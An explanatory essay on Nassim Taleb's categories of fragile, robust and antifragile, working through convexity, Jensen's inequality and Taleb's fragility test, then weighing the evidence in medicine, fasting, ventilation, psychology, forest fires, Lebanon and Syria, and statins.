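# Taleb's fragile, robust and antifragile: the three categories of Antifragile (2012)

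## The three categories and the test that separates them

In *Antifragile* (2012), Nassim Nicholas Taleb sorts things by how disorder affects them. Fragile things lose from it, robust things stay about the same, and antifragile things gain. Taleb traded options before becoming a professor of risk engineering at New York University. The book is the fourth in a series on uncertainty whose best-known volume, *The Black Swan* (2007), deals with rare, unforeseen events that have large consequences. Taleb coined the word "antifragile", and it covers a wide range of examples. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* lists taxi drivers, the Mafia, weightlifting, the philosopher Seneca and small restaurants, and admits to finding the message hard to extract. A simple piece of mathematics about curves and averages connects the examples.

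Taleb and West (2023), in *Working with Convex Responses*, trace the idea to finance, and specifically to the payoffs of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. One such contract is the option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to do something later, such as buy at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trader pays $5 for the right to buy it at $100 in a year. If the price is still $100 then, the right is worthless and the trader has lost $5. If the price is equally likely to end at $80 or $120, the trader lets the option lapse at $80 and makes $20 at $120. That averages $10, or $5 after the cost of the option. If the two possible prices are $60 and $140, the average profit rises to $15. The average share price is $100 in all three cases, and the trader can never lose more than $5. A wider spread of prices therefore benefits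 the option's holder and hurts its seller by the same amount.

Traders had names for this property, such as "long vega", long before 2012, but Taleb and West say no other field did. In *How Things Gain from Disorder*, a talk at Stanford, Taleb (2013) began his own story with a chart of an option portfolio's daily swings to introduce what he calls fat tails. The tails of a distribution are the rare, extreme outcomes at either end, and in a fat-tailed distribution they account for much of the total.

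### The triad

Taleb opens the book's first chapter, *Between Damocles and Hydra*, at a post office, where someone is sending champagne glasses to a cousin in Siberia and stamps the parcel "fragile". The true opposite would be a parcel marked "please mishandle", whose contents improve when postal workers throw it about. Arriving unharmed is the worst outcome for those contents but the best outcome for the glasses. When Taleb asks people for the opposite of fragile, most answer "robust" or "solid", but a solid parcel needs no stamp.

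Taleb illustrates each category with a myth. Damocles, who represents the fragile, dines under a sword hanging from a single horsehair that will sooner or later snap. The Phoenix, which represents the robust, burns and rises from its ashes unchanged. The Hydra, which represents the antifragile, grows two heads for each one cut off, though it gains only from some kinds of harm, and Heracles eventually kills it with the help of fire. Taleb uses the story of Damocles to argue that nobody can forecast when the sword will fall, but one can often measure the strength of the hair.

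Taleb (2011) had already set out the three categories in *Antifragility*, a short essay for the website Edge, as a table he called the Triad. He wrote that its items, in about thirty rows, were only those for which he could find general concavities and convexities, the two kinds of curve explained in the next part, but he gave no curves for most of them. Six rows follow, slightly shortened. The right-hand column, which is not Taleb's, shows how far each row can be checked.

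| Domain | Fragile | Robust | Antifragile | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | Softening, atrophy | Recovery | Muscle growth, hormesis (benefit from small doses of a harmful thing) | Yes: researchers can vary the dose and record the response |
| Finance | Debt | Equity | Venture capital | Largely: payoffs are sums of money |
| Science and technology | Directed research | Opportunistic research | Tinkering by trial and error | Partly: costs are on record, but the value of a discovery is hard to price |
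| Political systems | Centralised nation-state | Small states under a large empire | Decentralised city-state | Assertion: no agreed stressor or scale of harm |
| Reputation | Academics, executives, politicians | Postal workers, truck drivers | Artists, writers | Assertion, though one could test parts of it |
| Literature | E-reader | Book | Oral tradition | Assertion |

Several other rows have an empty middle cell. One, for example, lists company income as fragile and executives' bonuses as antifragile.

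### Convexity and Jensen's inequality

Taleb's test classifies things by how much benefit or harm they get from a stressor, which is anything that acts on them and can vary in size, such as a load, a dose or a price move. The category depends on the shape of the curve that plots this response against the size of the stressor, with benefit counted upwards. If an uneven stressor gives a better average result than a steady one of the same mean, the response is convex, and the curve bends upwards like a smile. If the uneven stressor gives a worse average result, the response is concave, and the curve bends downwards like a frown. If the curve is a straight line, the average result is the same either way.

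Taleb's example of a concave response is a grandmother's health. Two hours in a room at 70°F will do her no harm. An hour at 0°F followed by an hour at 140°F has the same average temperature but may well kill her. The average is misleading because her health depends on the temperature at each moment, and she cannot recover what she loses at the extremes.

For the convex case he uses a die. The average throw is 3.5, and 3.5 squared is 12.25. The squares of the six faces (1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36) add up to 91, so their average is 15.17. Someone who receives the square of each throw therefore gets more on average than the square of the average throw. The gap of 2.92 is the variance of the die, the usual measure of spread, so it grows as the throws become more scattered. A coin marked 3 and 4 and a coin marked 1 and 6 both average 3.5, but the average square is 12.5 for the first and 18.5 for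 the second.

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the general result in 1906. Jensen's inequality is a mathematical theorem that requires no empirical assumptions. It states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, and that the reverse holds for a concave function.

Taleb went much further in 2011, writing that by this property alone, things that gain from rare shocks will still be around in the future and things that suffer from them will eventually be gone. That does not follow, because Jensen's inequality compares two averages, and a thing with a concave response to small, infrequent shocks may suffer so little harm that it outlasts all its rivals. Taleb does add that the effect depends on the degree of concavity, which one would have to measure.

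"Fragile" always means fragile to a particular stressor over a particular range of sizes, so the range matters as much as the shape of the response. If the temperature in the grandmother's room varies between 68°F and 72°F, her health is unaffected, so she is robust over that range. In the same essay, Taleb describes a portfolio that is slightly concave to a small fall in the market but not to an extreme one.

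### Why a breakable thing bends downwards

Taleb argues that nothing fragile can respond in a straight line, with harm in strict proportion to the shock, and the argument is the best in the book. *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter (Taleb, 2012), starts from a rabbinical story. A king has sworn to crush his son with a great stone and regrets the oath. His adviser suggests breaking the stone into pebbles and pelting the boy with those, which weigh the same in total but do trivial harm.

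Large shocks do disproportionately more harm to a coffee cup than small ones. A cup on a desk takes a vast number of tiny knocks from spoons, saucers and fingers, and very few falls. If each knock did its proportional share of the damage of a fall, the cup would have broken long ago. Taleb makes the same point about jumping. He puts the limit of survival at a fall of roughly thirty feet, or about 9,100 millimetres. If harm rose in proportion to height, each one-millimetre bump would do 1/9,100 of the damage of that fall, and walking ten thousand steps in a day would kill a person.

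Small shocks are far more common than large ones. By Taleb's figures, there are around 8,000 earthquakes a day below magnitude 2, and financial markets have at least ten thousand moves of 0.1% for every move of 10%. Anything that has lasted in such surroundings has in effect already passed the test of small shocks, but how it will respond to a large one remains unknown.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, state the test for fragility as an inequality. They write harm as a negative number, Π, that depends on the stress z. Up to the breaking point, Π(nz) < nΠ(z) for any n above 1, so one shock of size nz does more damage than n shocks of size z. They take this to mean that the curve is concave, but strictly it means that harm per unit of stress keeps rising. The curve must then bend downwards overall, though it can still straighten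 out over short stretches.

The argument is sound for cups, bridges and car bumpers, but it has a gap when applied to living things. A body, unlike a cup, repairs small injuries between knocks, so a person's survival is some evidence of healing as well as of a curved response.

### The formal definition

Taleb and Douady, a mathematician, define fragility through the left tail, where the bad outcomes lie. They begin by choosing a threshold K, the level below which the damage becomes serious. Next they add up the losses beyond K, weighting each by its probability and measuring it from the centre of the distribution. Call that total ξ. The remaining ingredient is the downside variability, s⁻, which is the average distance by which outcomes fall short of the centre, counting the good outcomes as zero. Fragility at K is then the rate at which the first quantity grows with the second:

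**fragility at K = ∂ξ(K) / ∂s⁻**

In words, it is how much the expected loss beyond the threshold increases when the downside becomes a little more variable.

The tail needs separate attention because a modest error about ordinary variability becomes a large error about disasters, and the error grows as the disasters become more remote. In a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with K two standard deviations below the centre, widening the whole distribution by a quarter makes the expected loss beyond K about 2.6 times as large. With K at four standard deviations, the same widening makes it about 22 times as large. Taleb wrote in his 2011 essay that a 25% error in the standard deviation can raise the expected loss from remote events a billionfold, but this holds only for thresholds more than ten standard deviations away.

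People rarely know the probability distribution for a cup or a bank, so Taleb and Douady prove a theorem that lets them work from the response curve. If something depends on an outside stressor, a response curve that is concave on the harmful side makes it more fragile than the stressor itself, provided that the threshold K is far enough out and the curve is nearly straight elsewhere. In the Gaussian case, "far enough" means about 1.6 standard deviations. The choice of K can also reverse a ranking, because an exposure that is more fragile than another at a mild threshold may be much less fragile at a severe one.

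On this definition, a thing is robust beyond K if its fragility stays under some small limit at K and at every worse level. The book and the paper differ on antifragility. In the chapter Random House published, Taleb writes that mathematically "antifragility is fragility with a negative sign in front of it". Taleb and Douady write that it is "not quite the mirror image". It requires both a gain from variability on the good side and an absence of fragility on the bad side, so measuring it takes at least two numbers.

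The share from earlier illustrates the difference. Suppose an investor owns the share and also holds the option to buy another at $100, ignoring what the option cost. If the price moves $20 either way, the investor loses $20 or gains $40, an average gain of $10. If it moves $80 either way, the investor loses $80 or gains $160, an average gain of $40. The response is convex, and the average gain grows as the swing widens, but so does the possible loss. An investor who bought on borrowed money and cannot survive a loss of $50 faces an even chance of ruin in the second case, despite the average gain of $40. An investor who holds only the option meets both conditions, because the response is convex and the loss cannot exceed $5. Taleb's later work keeps to the stricter version, and Taleb and West require a constraint on the left tail and confine the property to one variable and one range.

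### The detection test

The definition is hard to apply directly, so Taleb took a shortcut from option trading, where risk managers nudge a price up and down to uncover hidden exposures. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, use it to check bank stress tests and forecasts of public debt. Let f be the outcome, p the level of the stressor and Δ the size of a swing around it. Then compute

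**H = ½[f(p + Δ) + f(p − Δ)] − f(p)**

This is Jensen's inequality for two points. A negative H indicates fragility, an H near zero indicates robustness, and a positive H indicates antifragility. When a larger number is worse, as with debt or travel time, the signs are reversed.

Taleb and Douady give the example of a government that expects unemployment to average 9% over the next three years. Its model gives a deficit of 200 billion at that rate, but unemployment tends to stray by about one percentage point. At 8%, the deficit is 75 billion, which is 125 billion smaller. At 10%, it is 550 billion, which is 350 billion larger. The average of these two balances is −312.5 billion, so H = −312.5 − (−200) = −112.5 billion. The government may be exactly right about average unemployment and still underestimate its average deficit by more than a third, because it has treated a varying quantity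 as fixed. If the balances were −50, −200 and −350 billion, H would be zero and the single forecast would be enough.

The procedure for banks is much the same. If a regulator has tested a bank against a 15% fall in the stock market, Taleb and Douady would repeat the test at 10% and 20%. If the bank's losses increase much more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, it has hidden risk in larger falls. They mention the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which got into distress within days of comfortably passing a stress test.

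The method is attractive because it does not need an accurate model. A faulty tape measure gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. Similarly, a poor model may misstate a bank's losses but still show that they are accelerating. Taleb and colleagues require that the distribution of losses have a single peak, that the model's error run in the same direction throughout, and that the finer differences between results not change sign. Even so, a model that leaves out the mechanism by which losses accelerate, such as forced selling in a falling market, may produce a reassuring H near zero, because the test can detect only the curvature that the model contains.

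The labels also mean slightly more than H measures. An H of zero means indifference to variability, which is weaker than the immunity of a solid parcel. Someone who owns only a share loses $20 if it falls by $20 and gains $20 if it rises by the same amount, so H is zero, but a crash still hurts them. A positive H is also not enough to establish antifragility, since the investor with the share and the option has an H of +40 on the wider swing and may still be bankrupt. The test is most reliable for finding fragility, which is what its designers wanted it for.

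### A theorem and its applications

In *Creative Resilience*, a review of the book for *Nature*, the psychologist and science writer Michael Shermer (2012) praised Taleb's insistence on chance but suspected hindsight and confirmation bias in the choice of examples. He used size as his test case. Taleb holds that large things are fragile because a sudden squeeze costs them disproportionately more. His favourite illustration is Société Générale. In January 2008 the French bank discovered a rogue trader's hidden position of about $70 billion in stock-index futures and sold it within three days, with gross losses of €6.4 billion. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion over several weeks might have moved prices relatively little. This is plausible, since a large forced sale pushes down the price the seller receives, but nobody could test the alternative.

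Taleb then turns to company mergers and extinct mammoths, an argument that was easier for Shermer to criticize because it is simple to pick out large animals and firms that died. Shermer wrote that boa constrictors and many large mammals are holding their own, and that Apple and Google were flourishing. Taleb's draft chapter, however, names boa constrictors among the big animals that tend to die out quickly. Shermer also complained that the book has no checklist of steps a company or country could take to prepare.

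Taleb replied in *Nature* in early 2013, in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, that the review had mischaracterised the concept. He wrote that the book contains some fifty rules of thumb, all based on identifying convex responses. In his view, measuring an item's fragility requires knowing only whether it is "accelerating towards harm or benefit", not its history or statistics. He described the relation between fragility, convexity and sensitivity to disorder as mathematical and "not derived from empirical data".

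This is a sound defence of the theorem, which holds a priori and so cannot be refuted by examples of thriving pythons. But Shermer's examples bear on a different claim, that large animals and large companies have concave responses, and a proof about concave curves cannot show that any particular thing has one. Whether something is accelerating towards harm has to be observed, and the test needs three values that somebody has to obtain. In the budget example they came from an econometric model. For a coffee cup, they could come from dropping a few cheap cups on a hard floor. For a city, a diet or a career, someone must first find out whether the response is convex, to which stressor and over what range.

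## Gains from small shocks in bodies, populations and states

*Antifragile* describes several ways in which small harms can bring gains. A body can overcompensate for a stressor, as a muscle does when it grows back thicker after heavy lifting. A population can improve because its weaker members fail, as a city's restaurants do when the bad ones close. Frequent small shocks can stop a large one from building up, as when regular small fires clear a forest of the dead wood that would fuel a large fire. Taleb treats all three as gains from disorder, but each depends on different facts, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

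### Hormesis and convexity

Hormesis is the benefit from small doses of a harmful thing. *Adaptive signal theory*, a 2026 article on psychological distress, illustrates it with examples such as bones that become denser under load. According to legend, Mithridates, king of Pontus, took small amounts of poison to protect himself against a large one.

Hormesis is different from antifragility, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a dose x gives a benefit of 4x − x². A dose of 1 gives a benefit of 3, a dose of 2 gives the maximum of 4, and any dose above 4 does harm. This is hormesis, but the curve bends downwards at every dose. Alternating between doses of 0.5 and 1.5 therefore gives benefits of 1.75 and 3.75, and their average of 2.75 is less than the 3 from a steady dose of 1. This body needs the stressor but does best when the dose is constant.

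Many drugs have an S-shaped response instead, with little effect at low doses, then a steep rise, then a plateau. In a simple example, x²/(1 + x²), the better schedule depends on the average dose.

| Response | Average dose | Result of steady dosing | Uneven doses | Average result of uneven dosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x − x² | 1 | 3 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.75 |
| x²/(1 + x²) | 0.4 | 0.138 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.152 |
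| x²/(1 + x²) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 and 1.4 | 0.463 |

In *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, Taleb (2018) conjectures that any smooth response that starts flat at zero and has a ceiling must be convex at low doses and concave near the top. The conjecture does not cover the curve 4x − x², which rises steeply from the start. Taleb finds few medical examples of that kind but does not rule them out.

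Taleb and West give a formula for the dose at which an S-shaped curve stops being convex, which is 0.577 for the curve in the table. This dose exactly separates the averages at which varying the dose raises the result from those at which it lowers it only when the swings are small. At an average dose of 0.6, just above that point, a swing of 0.1 either way slightly lowers the average result, from 0.2647 to 0.2644, but a swing of 0.4 raises it to 0.269. For large swings, Taleb and West therefore compare the two schedules directly.

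### Cancer drug schedules

Oncologists commonly give the largest dose a patient can tolerate, at regular intervals. Taleb and West propose varying the dose where the response is convex, for example by giving 120% of the usual dose and then 80%, or 140% and then 60%.

Their calculation depends on how fast the tumour grows or shrinks at each dose. Suppose it shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a week on the full dose, 10% on the 60% dose and 50% on the 140% dose. Two weeks on the full dose leave 67% of the cells alive. A week on each of the other doses uses the same total amount of drug and leaves 55%. But if the 140% dose shrank the tumour at only 25% a week, the uneven schedule would leave 70% and the steady one would be better.

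In one experiment that Taleb and West cite, weekly doses of a drug that blocks a growth receptor reduced lung tumours in mice more than daily doses adding up to the same amount. Most of their other examples combine higher peaks with breaks for recovery, so they show that patients or animals can tolerate such schedules but do not isolate the effect of uneven dosing. Real tumours also contain both sensitive and resistant cells. Taleb and West show that the response of such a mixture can switch between convex and concave several times as the dose rises, so a schedule worked out on one type of cell may be wrong for the whole tumour.

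### Fasting

Taleb and West apply the same reasoning to food. They argue that if the body's response is nonlinear, eating once a day has a different effect from eating the same calories in three meals. They mention the Eastern Orthodox calendar, with about two hundred days of vegan fasting a year and meat concentrated on Sundays and holidays.

In the 2018 paper, Taleb claims only that if intermittent fasting works, the response to food is convex, and vice versa. He does not assert that either is true. If people get no more benefit from an uneven supply of calories than from a steady one with the same total, their response is not convex over that range.

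In the cleanest test, a small trial reported in *A randomized controlled trial to isolate the effects of fasting*, Templeman, Smith and colleagues (2021) assigned 36 lean, healthy adults to three diets for three weeks. One group ate 75% of their usual calories every day. Another alternated between nothing and 150%, which also averages 75%. The third alternated between nothing and 200%, so they fasted without cutting their total. The steady dieters lost 1.91 kg, of which 1.75 kg was fat. The fasters on the same total lost 1.60 kg, of which only 0.74 kg was fat. The fat-loss response in this trial was therefore concave, since varying intake around the same average led to less fat loss. The group that fasted without eating less had no significant weight loss, and measures of metabolic health after meals did not differ significantly between the groups.

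Larger reviews compare fasting with ordinary dieting but do not always match total calories. *Intermittent fasting for adults with overweight or obesity* (Garegnani, Oltra and colleagues, 2026), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled 21 trials with 1,430 participants. Those who fasted lost 0.33 percentage points more of their starting weight than those who received regular dietary advice (95% confidence interval from 0.92 points more to 0.26 points less). The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty.

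Some results favour fasting. BMJ Group reported in June 2025 that, in an analysis of 99 trials with 6,582 adults, alternate-day fasting produced 1.29 kg more weight loss than continuous calorie restriction. This was less than the 2 kg that the researchers considered clinically important, and trials of 24 weeks or longer did not show the advantage. Li and Li (2026), in *Intermittent fasting versus continuous energy restriction in MASLD*, also found 1.29 kg more weight loss with fasting, in nine trials with 894 patients who had fatty liver disease.

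These differences may come from eating less in total. The *International Society of Sports Nutrition position stand* on weight-loss diets (2026) argues this for alternate-day fasting. In one trial it describes, people who fasted on alternate days cut their intake by about 34%, while people who only restricted their eating hours cut theirs by 15%. It also describes trials in which people who fasted two days a week lost more fat than steady dieters who ate the same number of calories. However, the fasters also ate more nutritious food and spread their protein over the day, so the schedule was not the only difference. A meta-analysis of 15 studies tested Taleb and West's own comparison, between few meals and many, fairly directly. The studies covered one to nine meals a day, and the meta-analysis found no effect of meal frequency on weight.

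Weight, then, seems to respond to calories almost linearly over the range that dieters use. Taleb and West are also interested in insulin resistance and cancer, and they imagine a schedule of one 24-hour fast a week, three days a quarter and a full week every five years. The trials, which last 12 weeks on average, are too short to test a fast repeated every five years.

### Mechanical ventilation

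Mechanical ventilation provides a better physical reason to expect convexity. The lung's air sacs can collapse in severe illness, and reopening one may take more pressure than an ordinary breath supplies. An occasional deep breath can reach that pressure even when steady, average breaths never do. Healthy breathing is also uneven. According to Taleb and West's summary of the literature, continuous high pressure raises mortality, but occasional spikes can help reopen collapsed sacs.

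Animal experiments were encouraging, but patient trials have not confirmed the benefit. *Effects of Different Levels of Variability and Pressure Support Ventilation* was a randomised crossover trial in one intensive care unit. Patients with mild to moderate acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, received ventilation on different settings for 45 minutes each. The first part of the trial changed the variability of the pressure support while keeping its average constant, which is the comparison needed to test the theory. Variability did not improve oxygenation, and at high levels the ventilator was less well synchronised with the patient's own breathing.

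Forty-five minutes is too short to show whether patients recover sooner. A larger randomised trial, ViPS, was designed to measure how long patients took to come off the ventilator, with the same average breath size in both groups. Syfrah's *Variable Pressure Support Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 130 participants and reports that the trial stopped because of slow recruitment. The mechanism remains plausible, but the gain for patients is unproven.

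### Growth through adversity

Psychologists were studying gains from hardship well before 2012. *Posttraumatic Growth as a Pathway to Wellness for Individuals and Organizations* (Tedeschi, Moore and Greene, 2025) describes the model of post-traumatic growth, in which a trauma disrupts a person's core beliefs and the person rebuilds an account of their life through reflection. Some then report closer relationships or a changed philosophy of life. Donald Robertson, a psychotherapist and writer on Stoicism, objects in *Stoicism Book Review* that Taleb concedes the similarity to antifragility in passing and then ignores the research. Robertson counted 843 publications mentioning the subject in the medical database PubMed. He adds that *Antifragile* hardly mentions one of their most consistent findings, that strong social support predicts how well people do after trauma.

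This is a fair complaint about scholarship, but the neglected research does not clearly support Taleb. Much of it relies on survivors' own reports of how they have changed. For *Growth following adversity is rare* (2025), Bonner, Hankin and colleagues instead followed 682 children and adolescents over time and used reports from several informants. Adversity at the start was not associated with later changes in self-control or emotional stability, and rising adversity was associated with less growth. A small group grew despite adversity. Bonner and colleagues suggest that the popular belief in growth through adversity survives because people notice this minority and overlook the rest.

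In *Antifragility and Growth Through Adversity*, Holton, Wright and colleagues (2026) conclude that empirical work on antifragility remains scarce. They found 18 studies of it in people and set aside another 29 on non-human systems such as robots and supply chains. They call for better measures and for models of specific doses, and they leave open whether antifragility is a state, a trait or a process. Taleb's medical paper is stricter and limits the analysis to responses that can be expressed as a quantity. Even a reliable finding that moderate hardship benefits people would establish only hormesis. To show convexity, researchers would have to compare people who had the same total hardship in different patterns.

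### Populations that improve when members fail

Selection can improve a population without any individual getting stronger. Suppose two restaurants with an average quality of 100 open on a street, and only the better one survives. If they score 90 and 110, the survivor is a 110, but if they score 60 and 140, it is a 140. The wider spread produces a better survivor even though neither restaurant has improved. The street's response to that spread is convex, like an option's payoff, because the worse result is discarded.

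Taleb accepts the harm to individuals. Astral Codex Ten explains that, in his view, each start-up or city-state is fragile, but the system they belong to is antifragile because it adapts as they die. The label therefore depends on whose outcome one measures. Diners gain from the turnover of restaurants, but an owner who has put all their savings into one may be ruined. The population also needs new entrants and failures that don't cause other failures. When one bank's collapse brings down its lenders, the surviving banks are damaged too.

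Whether a species benefits from variation depends on what varies. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten points out that animals in a constant 70-degree climate become very good at living at 70 degrees, and would outcompete animals adapted to wild swings as long as the climate stayed constant. He suggests that Taleb has mutations in mind, which supply the variants that selection works on. Taleb and Douady claim more narrowly that a more volatile environment raises the relative survival rate of robust species. A species' relative survival can rise even while its numbers fall. If a shock kills 90% of one species and 50% of an equally numerous rival, the rival's share of the total rises from a half to five-sixths.

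### Suppressed volatility

Taleb introduces the third mechanism with two brothers. John works for a large bank that pays him $3,000 every month. George drives a taxi and averages the same, but his income varies from month to month. John's income drops to zero when his bank fails, though he had thought he was safer than George. George gets early warning from his bad weeks and can move to a busier district or take on other work.

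The story is meant to show that a smooth record can hide a large risk and that smoothing creates the risk. The first claim is true of John's salary and of any other steady income that can stop suddenly. As for the second, John's salary did not cause his bank to fail, though it may have kept him from preparing. George also faces large risks, since an injury could end his career and a ride-hailing app can take business from every driver in the city at once.

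Forest fires illustrate the causal claim better. Suppose dead wood builds up by one unit a year and each fire burns all of it, doing damage equal to the square of the amount. A fire every five years does 25 units of damage, or 500 over a century. If firefighters put out the small fires and a large one escapes control every fifty years, each large fire does 2,500 units of damage, or 5,000 over the century, ten times as much as without suppression. But if the wood rots as fast as it falls once five units have built up, the rare fires do only 25 units each, or 50 over the century, a tenth of the damage without suppression. Taleb's conclusion therefore requires both that the hazard keeps accumulating and that damage grows faster than the hazard. Dry pine forests that used to burn every decade or so are close to the first case. A few decades of firefighting make much less difference in wet forests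 that naturally burn once in several centuries.

Taleb extends the argument to bailouts and wars. He argues that rescuing failing companies leaves an economy full of weak ones that eventually fail together. He also compares the frequent small wars of the past to controlled burns, and thinks that alliances which prevent them lead to a larger one later. The argument against bailouts is stronger than the one about war, because rescued companies keep their debts and their lenders learn to expect help. For war, Taleb would have to show that hostility builds up in peacetime like dead wood and that fighting uses it up. A small war can also leave grievances or draw in allies, as the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia did in 1914.

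### Lebanon and Syria

Taleb applies this argument to whole states by comparing Lebanon and Syria. He writes that about a century ago the two had similar wealth per person and the same culture, languages and food. The Baath Party took power in Syria in the 1960s and began a centralised modernisation, which Taleb symbolises with office buildings replacing the old bazaars. Lebanon had a weak state and went through a devastating civil war, but he estimates that when he was writing it had "between three and six times the wealth of Syria".

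Syria's later history seems to support Taleb. After decades of enforced calm under one party, a civil war broke out in 2011 and wrecked the country. A theory of suppressed volatility predicts this kind of break, though not its date. But drought, uprisings elsewhere in the region and foreign intervention all contributed to the war.

Lebanon's history since then is much harder to reconcile with the book, because decades of political shocks had not made the country's finances safe. In 2019 its banks began to block people from withdrawing their savings, in 2020 the government defaulted on its foreign debt, and the currency then lost more than nine-tenths of its value. Astral Codex Ten remarks drily on how much wisdom about risk Taleb finds in a country whose economy is collapsing.

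The collapse nevertheless looks like a case of Taleb's mechanism. From 1997, Lebanon's central bank held the currency at about 1,500 to the dollar by attracting dollar deposits with high interest rates. Small movements in the exchange rate disappeared while the losses grew. Suppressed volatility may thus explain part of both disasters, but the contrast between a centralised and a decentralised state did not identify which country was safe. Lebanon had decentralised politics but a rigid currency, so a single label for the whole country is misleading. In any case, the two countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle the general claim.

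### One category or several

The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten asks whether antifragile things such as options, evolution and exercise have anything in common, or whether each gains for its own reasons. He also disputes the book's claim that Spartan hoplites are antifragile and bloggers fragile, noting that a single break in the ranks could doom a hoplite formation, while his own readership soared during the pandemic.

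Robertson doubts that the category needs a new word. One could say that decapitation, harmful to most creatures, is good for the Hydra. That description works for the Hydra but not for dosing schedules. In the table above, giving the same total of a drug unevenly does more good when the average dose is low and less good when it is high. The word "convex" captures this effect of uneven dosing, while "beneficial" does not.

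Taleb also uses convexity to explain what his examples have in common. An option, a street of competing restaurants and a muscle can all have a convex response, which is why a trader's test can also be applied to a drug. But their gains don't share a cause, so knowing that a response is convex is not enough to know how to produce the gain. A muscle needs rest between sessions, selection needs some members to fail, and a dry forest needs someone to let small fires burn.

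Taleb and West also list fifteen forms of disorder, including volatility, error, time and stressors, and state that anything with a positive sensitivity to one has a positive sensitivity to all the others. The hormesis curve is a counterexample, because at a dose of 1, a little more of the stressor raises the benefit, but more variation around that average lowers it.

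## Harm from intervention and improvement by removal

A forest service that puts out every small fire may make things worse despite its good intentions. Taleb calls this kind of harm iatrogenics, a medical term that Taleb and West define as "harm done by the healer". Taleb applies it to any intervention, including government policy. The argument is most exact in medicine, because doctors can count the people they help and the people they hurt.

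### Severity and the size of the harm

Sicker patients have more to gain from treatment. In Taleb's simplified example from blood-pressure studies, a certain drug has about a 5% chance of helping a patient whose pressure is just above normal, 26% if it is high and 72% if it is severe. Side effects are no rarer when the illness is mild, so he assumes the same rate in all three groups. If that rate is higher than the benefit in the mildest cases, treating them does net harm, even though the drug does a great deal of good in severe cases.

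Taleb gives no figure for the harm. The table below assumes two, purely for illustration, and lets one patient harmed cancel one patient helped.

| Blood pressure | Helped per 100 (Taleb's figures) | Net result if 10 per 100 suffer harm (assumed) | Net result if 1 per 100 suffers harm (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly raised | 5 | −5 | +4 |
| High | 26 | +16 | +25 |
| Severe | 72 | +62 | +71 |

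Doctors should leave the mild group untreated at the higher harm rate but treat everybody at the lower one. Taleb is right that a policy for severe cases does not carry over to mild ones, but whether to treat the mild cases depends on the harm rate, which has to be measured. It also depends on how much weight each outcome gets, since most people would accept several dizzy spells to avoid one stroke.

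Taleb presents this as an application of convexity, with benefit curving upwards as the illness gets worse. The argument also holds if benefit rises with severity in a straight line, because the benefit would still fall below a constant harm in milder cases, provided the harm is large enough.

### Hidden harms and the burden of proof

Some harms go unnoticed because they are too rare or too slow to appear. Suppose a drug gives every patient a benefit of 1 unit, but one patient in a thousand also suffers a loss of 2,000. The average result is a loss of 1 unit per patient. Yet if 500 people take the drug in a trial, there is a 61% chance that none of them suffers the loss, and the investigators will report a small, reliable benefit. They would have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

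A severely ill patient gains enough from treatment to justify the risk of harm, but a mildly ill one gains little and has a long healthy life to lose. Taleb therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. He argues that nobody needs evidence of harm to regard a drug or an unnatural procedure as dangerous. For example, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s. The relief was immediate but minor, and the damage to their babies appeared months later.

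The rule causes harm that is just as hard to see. If a useful drug is held back and someone has a heart attack that the drug would have prevented, nobody can tell that caution harmed that person.

One of the book's examples of careless intervention is a survey of 1,000 eleven-year-old schoolchildren in New York, published by the American Child Health Association in 1934. 611 of them had already had their tonsils out. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174. Other doctors then examined the 215 children the first group had passed and recommended it for 99. A third group examined the remaining 116 and recommended it for 51.

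If the first doctors had correctly identified the children who needed surgery, the later ones should have found few more. Instead, each group chose about 45% of the children it saw, almost the same result as picking children at random at that rate. The survey recorded recommendations, not results, so it cannot establish that the operation did harm, but it does suggest that many children had surgery, with its risks of bleeding and anaesthesia, for no good reason. Later trials in Pittsburgh by Jack Paradise and colleagues fit the severity argument well. Surgery reduced throat infections in severely affected children, but in moderately affected ones the investigators judged the benefit too small to justify the risk.

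### Statins for people at low risk

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are one of Taleb's two main medical cases. In 2018 he wrote that they appear to benefit the very ill but that this benefit does not extend to people with milder conditions, and he pointed to more or less hidden harm to muscles. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander writes that to justify giving statins to healthy people, one would have to be very sure that the studies showing a benefit are right, and equally sure of the studies showing no serious side effects.

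Cardiologists accept the form of the argument. *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* (2026) also argues that harms are roughly constant and so matter most where the benefit is smallest. The dispute is over the numbers. In *The effects of lowering LDL cholesterol with statin therapy* (2012), the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaborators pooled the individual records of 174,149 people from 27 trials and grouped the participants by predicted five-year risk of a major vascular event (a serious coronary event, a stroke, or a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery).

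| Predicted five-year risk | Events per 1,000 people a year, control group | Events per 1,000 people a year, statin group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5% to 10% | 15.7 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 10% to 20% | 35.0 | 29.6 | 5.4 |
| 20% to 30% | 58.0 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| 30% or more | 98.2 | 76.4 | 21.8 |

The three higher-risk groups include some trials that compared a stronger statin regimen with a weaker one, which makes the benefit in those groups look smaller. Even so, the benefit is about twelve times as large in the top group as in the bottom one, so Taleb is right that it grows with severity. But people at low risk also benefit. And the benefit grows no faster than the risk, which rises more than seventeenfold, so there is no sign of an upward curve over the whole range.

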